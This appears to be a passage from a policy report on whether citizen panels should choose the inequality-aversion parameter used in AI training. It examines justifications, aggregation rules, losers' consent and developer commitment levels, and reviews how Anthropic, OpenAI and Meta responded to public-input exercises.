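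The settings must include everything else that affects the reward. For example, *Projection Optimization* subtracts a penalty from each reward when the model drifts from its starting point. A large enough penalty would keep the model almost unchanged whatever α the panel chose.

A general fairness score is a poor substitute for this material. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports values of about 0.99 on an index that reaches 1 when every group receives the same reward. An outcome with two groups at level 2 would get a perfect score, higher than policy B, even though B is better for both groups.

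Training a second large model would be expensive, so an auditor might have to use a pair of smaller models instead. A cheaper check would use choices that the panel made but the developer never saw. The auditor would convert the outcomes in those choices to the training formula's scale, enter them into the formula, and compare its rankings with the panel's. If staff had added 10 to every level and kept α at 0.48, the formula would rank A above B where the panel had chosen B, and the auditor could find the error before training began.

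## Whether a public panel should settle a question of justice

An auditor can confirm that a developer trained a model with the panel's value of α, the inequality-aversion parameter, but that does not explain why the panel's answer should count. Few people think a vote could make slavery just, and choosing α is also a question of justice. The case for a panel rests largely on the claim that nobody can prove which value of α is right.

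### A fair procedure in place of a proof

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) doubts that any existing moral theory contains the whole truth. Even someone who had found the true theory probably could not persuade everyone by evidence and reasoning alone, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building that theory into a powerful AI system would therefore impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel looks instead for principles that people with different values can accept as fair. He considers three sources: beliefs that many cultures already share, such as support for human rights; the choices people would make behind a veil of ignorance; and democratic methods such as voting and public discussion.

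A proof that α = 1 is correct would justify using it even if users objected. Without such a proof, a developer needs some other justification, and giving the affected people a say might provide one. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, call this lack of a proof a "justificatory gap". They doubt that public input is enough by itself and suggest combining it with expert judgment.

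A panel also seems better suited to this task than to many others in AI governance. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are good at articulating values and at judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which requires speed and specialist knowledge. It recommends that officials handle emergencies within limits that an assembly helped set in advance. The essay is a blog post that offers no new evidence, and its author, Xiyue Zhang, is a student and a 2026 Non-Trivial research fellow. But its division of tasks fits α well, because developers can choose a distributive principle months before training.

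### When the majority is wrong

What most people favour may be unjust, especially to a minority. Suppose better-off users outnumber worse-off ones by nine to one, and everyone votes for the policy that serves them best. The policy that best serves the better-off users wins 90% of the vote, however badly it treats the rest. The political philosopher Adam Swift has written about the gap between public opinion on justice and philosophical argument about it. Gabriel thinks it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present-day morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices.

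Some defenders of democracy reply that large groups judge well. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if 101 people each have a 55% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 people, the figure is above 99.9%. But if a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority of 101 is right only 16% of the time, and adding people lowers that figure further. Steingrüber and Baum add that a group of experts could also benefit from the theorem. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which makes it hard to invoke when the reason for turning to a panel is that nobody is sure there is one.

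Members of a public panel may be prejudiced, but experts can be too, and a developer can limit the damage a panel might do. Steingrüber and Baum describe ways to divide the work between the public and experts. For example, the public could identify the relevant considerations, and experts could add any it missed or veto particular ones. A developer could also set certain protections, such as a minimum level of service for every group, before a panel meets to choose α, and could put the question to a new panel after a few years.

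### People who were not in the room

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that citizens outside a mini-public have no good reason to defer to its members. Someone who did not hear the witnesses cannot tell whether their testimony would have changed her mind. The members may match the population in age and education, but most of them may still hold views that she would reject after the same discussion. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a deliberative poll measures what the public would think under better conditions, which may differ from what people actually think.

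Supporters of panels can answer that people already accept the verdicts of trial juries they did not sit on. However, a trial jury applies a law that others made, while a panel on α would make the rule itself. Revel and Pénigaud offer a more modest defence of AI-assisted collective judgments, treating them as compasses that show possible directions and warning against using them to make binding decisions.

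A panel on α could have the same status if it published its reasons and the minority's, so that outsiders could assess the arguments. This would help only if people took up those arguments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on lotteries and deliberation, and urges more attention to the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour.

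### Whether AI needs a panel, and whose panel it would be

In *Against Democratizing AI*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that these calls do not answer a real demand for legitimacy, that they overlap with existing forms of governance, and that participation takes a lot of resources. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and Collective Decisions* that an assembly of one or two hundred people can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

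The point about legitimacy is stronger for some systems than for others. If users can easily switch to another assistant, a developer that chooses α = 0 hardly coerces them. But if a benefits agency's algorithm gives too little weight to hardship, a claimant cannot switch to another agency. Gabriel similarly suggests that less powerful AI may not need democratic endorsement, while systems that make decisions on a national scale may. Existing law does not make a panel redundant, since a rule against discrimination does not determine α. A legislature could set α, but the developer will be choosing it until one does.

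Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that developers treat people as equals only if they listen to those whom a system affects and take their needs seriously. This reason for participation does not depend on better results. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, also defend the idea of democratising AI, and classify eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions. But the argument from equal treatment supports listening to everyone affected, not only the 20 members of a panel. A developer relying on that argument would also need to take submissions from the public and respond to them.

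A company can also use a panel to lend legitimacy to a decision it has already framed, especially if members cannot reject the question. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* calls OpenAI's request for experiments in democratic input "too anodyne". The request described a democratic process as one in which a representative group decides on an outcome, but OpenAI did not intend the experiments to be binding, at least for now. Perceived legitimacy may also suffer when authorities do not honour a mini-public's recommendations, a risk that *Scaling Up* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) says earlier research had overlooked.

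Governments also frame the questions for their assemblies, so the best reply is to change who controls the framing. An independent body could write the question and choose the witnesses, and the members could have the right to reject the question. The company would state in advance what it will do in response to each possible answer. Privately sponsored assemblies can also consider distribution. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher et al. (2025) studied the Good Council for Redistribution, an Austrian assembly of 50 people that private organisers convened in 2024.

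### The distributive rule inside the panel

A panel that gives its members equal votes has already taken a position on how to treat people who disagree. Gabriel describes a similar difficulty when he writes that deciding how to vote on principles raises "the prospect of regress". If the panel's procedure is based on an assumption about distribution, its verdict may only repeat that assumption.

Equal votes do not in themselves imply α = 0, because votes distribute influence and α concerns how wellbeing is distributed. A prioritarian can want larger gains for badly-off users and still think everyone's judgment about α should count equally. The difficulty arises when members disagree and the organisers have to combine their answers.

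Suppose a member's satisfaction with the verdict is 3 minus the distance between the chosen α and the α they favour. The organisers could choose the α that gives the highest total satisfaction (the utilitarian rule), the highest product of the members' satisfactions (the rule at α = 1) or the highest satisfaction for the least satisfied member (maximin). The table applies each rule to two invented panels of three people and shows which policy would result if the user groups were the same size.

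| Values members favour | Highest total | Highest product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.3 and 1.5 | 0.3 (A) | 0.3 (A) | 0.75 (B) |
| 0, 0 and 3 | 0 (A) | 1 (B) | 1.5 (B) |

The circularity is harmless for the first panel. Maximin gives α = 0.75, but if the organisers then apply 0.75 to the members' own satisfaction, they get 0.3, and applying 0.3 gives 0.3 again. All three rules therefore lead to 0.3 once the panel treats its members by the principle it has chosen for users.

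For the second panel, the reasoning is circular because each of two starting rules selects itself. Maximising the total gives α = 0, which is the principle of maximising the total, while maximising the product gives α = 1, which is the principle of maximising the product. One result leads to policy A and the other to policy B. This circularity depends on the satisfaction scale. If satisfaction were 4 minus the distance, repeating the calculation would bring the second panel to α = 0 from all three starting rules.

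The circle is therefore a problem for only some panels. Organisers can test for it by announcing a main rule in advance and calculating the result under several others as well. If the same policy wins under all of them, the choice of rule did not affect the result. If different policies win, the organisers should report that the panel has not settled the question. Handing the question to experts would not avoid the problem, because three philosophers who favoured 0, 0 and 3 would also need a rule for combining their answers.

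### Whether the losing side accepts the result

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision "losers' consent." In *Losers' Consent in a Deliberative Assembly*, Blais, Daoust and colleagues (2025) looked for it among about 100 residents of Longueuil, a suburb of Montreal, who met for a weekend in June 2023. They listened to an expert, discussed in small groups and voted by secret ballot on four changes to local elections, including internet voting and votes for permanent residents. Of the 101 people who completed the final survey, 42 were never on the losing side, 38 lost once, 14 lost twice and 7 lost three times.

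Only two people were dissatisfied with how the assembly was conducted, and each had lost just one vote. Four of the seven who lost three times were very satisfied. On a satisfaction scale from 0 to 1, the estimated difference between losing every vote and losing none was 0.01. The standard error was 0.085, so the data are also compatible with a drop of 0.16, almost half the distance between "very satisfied" and "fairly satisfied", although Blais and colleagues describe their estimates as "precisely null".

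These losers had little at stake. The participants had volunteered, the assembly had no official mandate, and the questions were not prominent in public debate. The survey asked how the assembly was run, which people can like without accepting its decisions. The most emotional debate was about permanent residents, and losers on that vote were the least likely to be very satisfied, at 67%, although the gap between winners and losers was not statistically significant. Blais and colleagues also cite research on three longer assemblies in Canada and the Netherlands, where over 80% of those on the losing side were satisfied with the decision itself. In another experiment they cite, citizens who had not taken part were more supportive of assemblies that reached the decisions they wanted.

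Fulay and colleagues asked 181 people from Prolific to vote on more divisive issues: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic workers. Whatever they chose, participants then saw a simulated decision that went against them. The researchers varied two parts of the process. Some participants first gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system, and some explored a display of other people's predicted positions, with recordings of their experiences.

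The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations (90% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.01). Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. People's views on the policies did not change measurably, so they seem to have trusted the decision more without coming to agree with it. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but it also weakened the display's effect on trust, which was only about 0.18 among those interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants may have felt more invested in the process and reacted more strongly to losing. If so, members who had argued about α for several days might be harder to reconcile to the result than people who had only read about it.

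The experiment also shows why acceptance is weak evidence of fairness. The decisions were fictitious, and the researchers picked the displayed profiles so that average support matched the result they had chosen. Supporters and opponents of the same proposal saw opposite outcomes. The display still increased trust, so a company could use a similar one to make people more comfortable with a decision that no panel had made.

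### Choosing α, ruling out a range, or reviewing a proposal

These arguments bear differently on the three mandates a developer might give a panel.

| Mandate | What the panel decides | What the developer decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose α | One number | How to apply it | The rule for combining answers may determine the number |
| Rule out a range | Which values are unacceptable | A value among those that remain | The remaining values may favour different policies |
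| Review a proposal | Whether to accept it | What to propose | The developer controls the options |

Having the panel choose α leaves the developer the least discretion over its value, but it is the most demanding task for the panel. Outsiders must accept one exact figure from people they did not choose, and many members may find the question hard to understand. This option is best suited to a large panel whose result holds under different rules for combining members' answers.

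Ruling out a range of values requires less agreement. Members who favour 0.5, 1 and 2 can all reject values below 0.38, and with groups of equal size this is enough to rule out policy A. In the second invented panel, members who favour 0 and 3 could agree only to exclude values above 3. Both policies would remain possible, which accurately reflects their disagreement. The organisers would still need to decide how many members must object before the panel excludes a value. A range also resembles the advance limits that Xiyue recommends for emergencies.

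Reviewing a proposal is easier because members can examine its likely effects on particular users. But whoever makes the proposal has a large advantage. Suppose rejection would leave α at 0 and the median member favours 0.6. If members vote for whichever value is closer to their own, a proposal of 0.1 wins. The developer then trains policy A with the panel's approval, although most members favour a value at which B is better. Letting members amend the proposal would remove much of this advantage and might also make the process seem fairer. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a study of an algorithm for dividing goods. Explaining the rules did not make people see the algorithm as fairer, but letting groups discuss and change the allocation did, although 80% of the groups left it unchanged.

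A developer could combine the last two mandates. Before training, one panel would rule out a range of values for α, and the developer would propose one of the remaining values and publish its reasons. A second panel with new members would then review the proposal and could amend it. If this panel rejected the proposal without agreeing on an amendment, α would move to a fallback value chosen by the first panel, so the developer would gain nothing by proposing a value it expected the second panel to reject.

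## What the developers did with the results

A fallback value or a second panel constrains a developer only if the developer agrees to it beforehand. Anthropic had not decided in advance how it would accept or reject the public's rules, OpenAI let its own reviewers decide what to adopt, and Meta ran its 2023 forum without any agreement on what would follow. Anthropic still put one principle from its exercise into a commercial model, and OpenAI reworded parts of its Model Spec in response to its results.

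### Six levels of commitment

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) set out a scale from L0 to L5 for how much power an organisation hands to a democratic process. They based it partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control also passes in stages. The table applies the scale to a panel that has chosen 0.48 for α, the inequality-aversion parameter.

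| Level | Role of the panel | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Set α alone |
| L1 | Advises when the developer asks, on a question the developer chose | Use 0.48, change it or ignore it |
| L2 | Makes a complete decision that takes effect by default | Amend or veto 0.48, but only by a process or on grounds fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a decision that the developer cannot veto | Depart from 0.48 only if it proves infeasible, for example technically or legally |
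| L4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a preset condition arises, such as the launch of a new model | As at L3, but without choosing whether to convene the panel |
| L5 | Forms part of a democratic system that also decides when and how to hold panels | Act only within that system's checks and balances |

At L1 the panel can answer in any form, because staff will interpret the answer. From L2 upwards, staff must be able to implement the decision as it stands, so a panel choosing α would have to specify the user groups, the zero of the wellbeing scale and the value of α. A developer that bound itself only to α = 0.48 could still add 10 to every wellbeing level and train policy A.

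A company can operate at different levels for different decisions and can limit how long a commitment lasts, for example by making a verdict binding for two years. A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation could bind itself to a poorly made decision, so they assess the quality of the process separately, including whether members represent the population, know enough and have time to deliberate. A binding vote on α would carry that risk if a third of the voters could make little sense of the question, as happened in Layard and Oparina's survey.

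The next table places the exercises on the scale. Ovadya and colleagues classified Anthropic's exercise, Meta's forums and Meta's Oversight Board. The other classifications are this report's, based on their definitions.

| Exercise | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chatbot rules, 2023 | L1 | Anthropic decided what to do with the finished constitution |
| OpenAI's response rankings, 2025 | L1 | OpenAI's reviewers decided which proposals to adopt |
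| Meta's Community Forums on AI | L1 | The results inform policies and products without binding Meta |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | L1 at most | Company statements in the organisers' announcement welcome the results but promise no action |
| Brussels jury on electricity | Outside the scale | The AI system was hypothetical, so nobody had a decision to hand over |
| Meta's Oversight Board, rulings on single posts | L4 | The board regularly makes binding decisions |
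| Meta's Oversight Board, policy opinions | L1 | Meta may decline them |

Anthropic could have reached L2 with much the same exercise. It had agreed with the Collective Intelligence Project on criteria for removing unsuitable statements, but Ovadya and colleagues point out that L2 would also have required a set process for merging, rewording and finally accepting or rejecting the results. If Anthropic had promised to adopt whatever came out, the exercise would have reached L3.

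### The principle Anthropic kept

Anthropic appears to have used the Public model, which it trained on the public's 75 principles, only for research, and Ovadya and colleagues call it a "research model". Claude 3, the commercial model family Anthropic announced in March 2024, had a different constitution. According to its model card, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, most of the principles in that constitution were the same as those Anthropic had published in May 2023, five months before it reported the public exercise.

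Anthropic added one principle in response to the exercise, instructing Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Ovadya and colleagues also report that a clause from the exercise was used in a deployed model, citing the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025. The public's contribution therefore seems to have stayed in use for more than one generation of models.

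Anthropic credits the new principle with reducing stereotype bias. The 2023 experiment offers some support, since the Public model's improvement was especially large on questions about disability. But the two models' constitutions differed in more than this principle, so the comparison could not isolate its effect.

Of the principles the participants approved, this one comes closest to helping a group that assistants may serve badly. It does not specify how much other users should give up for that group, so it cannot be used to choose between policies A and B. It was also one of dozens of principles, so it may have had little weight in training.

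Anthropic published a new constitution in 2026 and treats it as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. Any other training or instruction should be consistent with it, so a distributive rule would have more force there than in a policy paper or a blog post. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline production models but not necessarily its other models, so a commitment to a panel would need to name the models it applied to.

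Anthropic says it publishes the constitution partly so that people can provide "useful feedback". Inviting comments differs from running a democratic process, which Ovadya and colleagues define by some kind of equality among participants at an essential stage. Commenters select themselves, and staff decide whose comments matter. Even if the new text protects users with disabilities, readers could not credit the 2023 participants for that protection unless Anthropic recorded where each passage came from.

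### What OpenAI adopted and declined

OpenAI had already consulted the public before its August 2025 survey. That February, it reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had directly informed some changes to the spec.

After the August survey, OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications, where the Spec's principles already supported what participants wanted but its wording left the matter open, and changes of principle, where participants disagreed with the Spec itself. Internal reviewers then weighed the public's preferences against product changes already under way, the company's safety policy and practical limits on deployment. They also considered whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent and whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. The researchers revised the proposals during the review. OpenAI adopted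 some, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

OpenAI also warned that it would be less likely to adopt a public proposal the higher the proposal ranked in the Spec's hierarchy of authority, especially at the top level, which it then called Platform. Each rule has an authority level, and when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Since September 2025 the levels, from highest to lowest, have been Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. "Developer" here means a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models, and neither these businesses nor their users can override a Root or System rule.

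If a panel on distribution proposed priority for the worst-off, OpenAI would be least likely to accept it as a Root rule, which would apply in every conversation. The principle would have a better chance of adoption as a Guideline, but a business could then instruct the model to put its premium customers first.

High-level changes are still possible. OpenAI adopted one on political content, which appears at Root level, the top of the hierarchy, in the 27 October version of its *Model Spec* (2025). It permits political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" if the content does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of OpenAI's post, the earlier wording already permitted general persuasive content on that condition. The revision made clear that this applies whatever the topic, politician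 or party. The assistant may write a speech for a named candidate, but it may not write a letter that plays on a particular neighbour's insecurities. The change may have succeeded at Root level because it was a clarification.

The other changes are hard to count because the 12 September 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credits the exercise with "several other improvements" but does not list them. One may be the October Spec's instruction that the assistant respond supportively to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the exercise had suggested participants would want. But OpenAI was also working with mental health experts that autumn to revise how its models handle distress, so the instruction could have come from that work.

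OpenAI turned down two proposals with considerable public support, according to OwnYourAI and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news aggregator's report.

| Proposal | OpenAI's response | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined | Risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale |
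| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Need for more research and product work on safeguards |

These reasons come from secondary accounts, but they fit the risks OpenAI says its reviewers considered. The October Spec still ruled out both kinds of content, except for erotica in contexts such as science, history or art, though OpenAI was exploring ways to let adults generate erotica. OpenAI's guide to its political campaigning rules, as of June 2026, also prohibited individualised or segmented campaign messages, even if a person reviewed them before sending.

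In both cases, the possible harm falls partly on people other than the user. A campaign might manipulate voters, and children might get access to erotica. Participants had ranked responses one prompt at a time without weighing such effects, so OpenAI had some reason not to treat their rankings as final. However, it could have put these objections to the participants and asked whether they still supported the proposals. A panel on α would have to weigh losses to third parties before reaching a decision, so it would be harder to overrule on these grounds.

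The release notes list three later updates to the Spec, the last in August 2026, and mention no new public input. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which any employee can comment or propose a change and a broad group of employees from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback regularly prompts updates, as do problems that staff notice, new safety policies and new products.

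### Follow-up at Meta and the other forum companies

The news site Democracy Technologies observed Meta's 2023 forum and reported that some participants were unsure why Meta was consulting them or what would happen to the results. Meta reviewed the results internally before deciding what to do. Kris Rose, its head of governance insights, said "the commitment is very real", but accepted that people would want evidence that a company was committed to using the results.

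Meta's generative AI and governance teams also chose the topics together with the Stanford researchers. Even if Meta had promised to follow the results, the promise would have covered only questions it had helped select, and none of the published questions concerned α.

Company statements about the 2025 Industry-Wide Forum are similarly general. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the participants' views underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, areas the company already focused on. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, said the forum showed how companies and researchers could work together to make agents responsive to users' needs. Neither named a product that their company had changed or would change.

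A product that matches a forum's recommendation is weak evidence that the forum influenced it. For example, participants wanted agents to get a user's approval before completing risky actions, but a company might have planned that feature anyway. Better evidence would be a dated record of the company's plans before the forum and a release note that named the finding and described what changed. OpenAI's September 2025 note provides some of this evidence. In it, OpenAI credits the public exercise but does not match each change to a finding.

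Meta has given much more power to its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content and users on its platforms. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust and has pledged to carry out its binding decisions unless that would break the law, but it has not made the same pledge about the board's recommendations. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta drew criticism in 2023 for not following a recommendation to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, who had posted videos threatening his opponents with violence.

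The board shows that an AI company can bind itself to outsiders' decisions, but it is a poor model for a panel on α. Its members have included human rights lawyers, journalists and a former prime minister, and Ovadya and colleagues note that Meta did not design it to represent the public. Its binding power is also over individual cases, whereas a value of α would affect every user at once. Meta's forums are meant to be representative, but their results are not binding.

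### Commitments short of full obedience

A developer could promise to respond to a panel's verdict without promising to follow it. Governments often agree only to consider the recommendations of their deliberative panels, and Democracy Technologies reports that several such processes have led to little or no action. A developer could go further by promising, for example, to publish within three months the value of α it will use, the wellbeing scale, and its reasons for departing from the panel's verdict. Journalists and users could then criticise bad reasons, although the developer could keep its decision.

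OpenAI's August 2025 post resembles such a reply, since it announced that the company had adopted some proposals and not others. But OpenAI wrote it by choice, and participants did not review the final proposals. A duty to reply would prevent the developer from staying silent about an unwelcome result and let members check whether it had understood them.

The developer could also make the panel's verdict the default, which is L2 on the scale. It would list its grounds for a veto before the panel met. For example, the list might contain illegality, technical infeasibility and a serious safety risk, and the panel might choose 0.48. If the developer preferred 0.3 because policy B would lose it paying customers, it would have to use 0.48, since losing customers is not on the list. If the list had included "product quality", the developer could probably have justified 0.3. Someone outside the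 company would also need to judge whether a ground applied, because the developer could interpret its own list too broadly.

The next table shows what would happen under each commitment if a panel chose 0.48 and the developer then used 0.3 instead. If the groups were equal in size, the change would replace policy B with policy A.

| Commitment | Consequence of using 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Advice only (L1) | None |
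| Duty to reply | The developer must disclose the change and explain it |
| Default with listed grounds for a veto (L2) | The developer breaks its promise unless a listed ground applies |
| Binding for two years (L3) | The developer breaks its promise unless 0.48 is infeasible |

In every row below the first, someone has to find out which value the developer used. An outside auditor could do this with access to the training settings and each group's results, but would also need the right to publish its findings without the developer's permission. An audit adds little at L1, where it could show at most whether staff had considered the advice. It works best when the developer has made a commitment specific enough for an auditor to tell whether it was kept.

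None of these promises is self-enforcing. Ovadya and colleagues distinguish an organisation's commitment to a decision from its technical and legal ability to bind itself. A company can withdraw a promise made in a blog post by publishing another post, but a contract with an independent body would be harder to abandon. A developer could begin with a public pledge to reply and add a contract once it had tested the process on a smaller question.

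### Why developers keep the last word

The developers' strongest argument is that they know things participants don't. OpenAI's reviewers knew about planned product changes and possible large-scale misuse that did not appear in the rankings. Members of a panel on α might likewise not know that the only available way to train policy B would weaken a safeguard. This supports a veto on grounds of safety or feasibility, but not replacing the panel's α with one that staff find fairer.

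OpenAI also argues that nobody can keep in mind the full range of a model's behaviour, its training and the consequences, and therefore wants reviewers from many departments. A jury of 20 would know less about all of these than the staff. But in the same post, OpenAI says that even very capable models need written rules because intelligence alone does not determine which ethical trade-offs to make. Nor does technical expertise. Staff can predict better than a jury how policy B would affect each group, but that knowledge does not determine how much a gain to the worse-off group should count.

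OpenAI adds that its staff can often reach consensus once they write down a trade-off precisely. That is a good reason to describe policies A and B in numbers before anyone debates them. But agreement among employees is weak evidence that users would accept the result, especially if employees resemble one group of users more than the other.

OpenAI also could not consult a panel on every revision of the Spec. It usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models, and organising a panel can take longer than that. But α need not change with each new model, so a developer could keep it the same for two years while staff kept revising other rules.

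Companies may also fear giving participants too much power. Democracy Technologies notes that governments face the same problem, since they have to promise participants meaningful influence without giving up too much control. A developer could add that it would be held responsible for any harm, while the panel's members would not. Restricting the panel to a range of α and allowing a veto on safety grounds would reduce this risk.

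The case for letting a developer make the final decision is weaker when it has a financial interest in the answer. Policy B, for example, may reduce revenue if better-off users pay for more expensive subscriptions. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for giving up control is stronger when a decision affects third parties, its effects are hard to avoid, and they are large enough to justify the cost of a democratic process. They also argue that such processes would cost companies much less than forced reorganisation, rushed compliance with new laws or a loss of public trust. They give no figures, and the argument may not persuade a company that expects little regulation and would lose its best customers under policy B.
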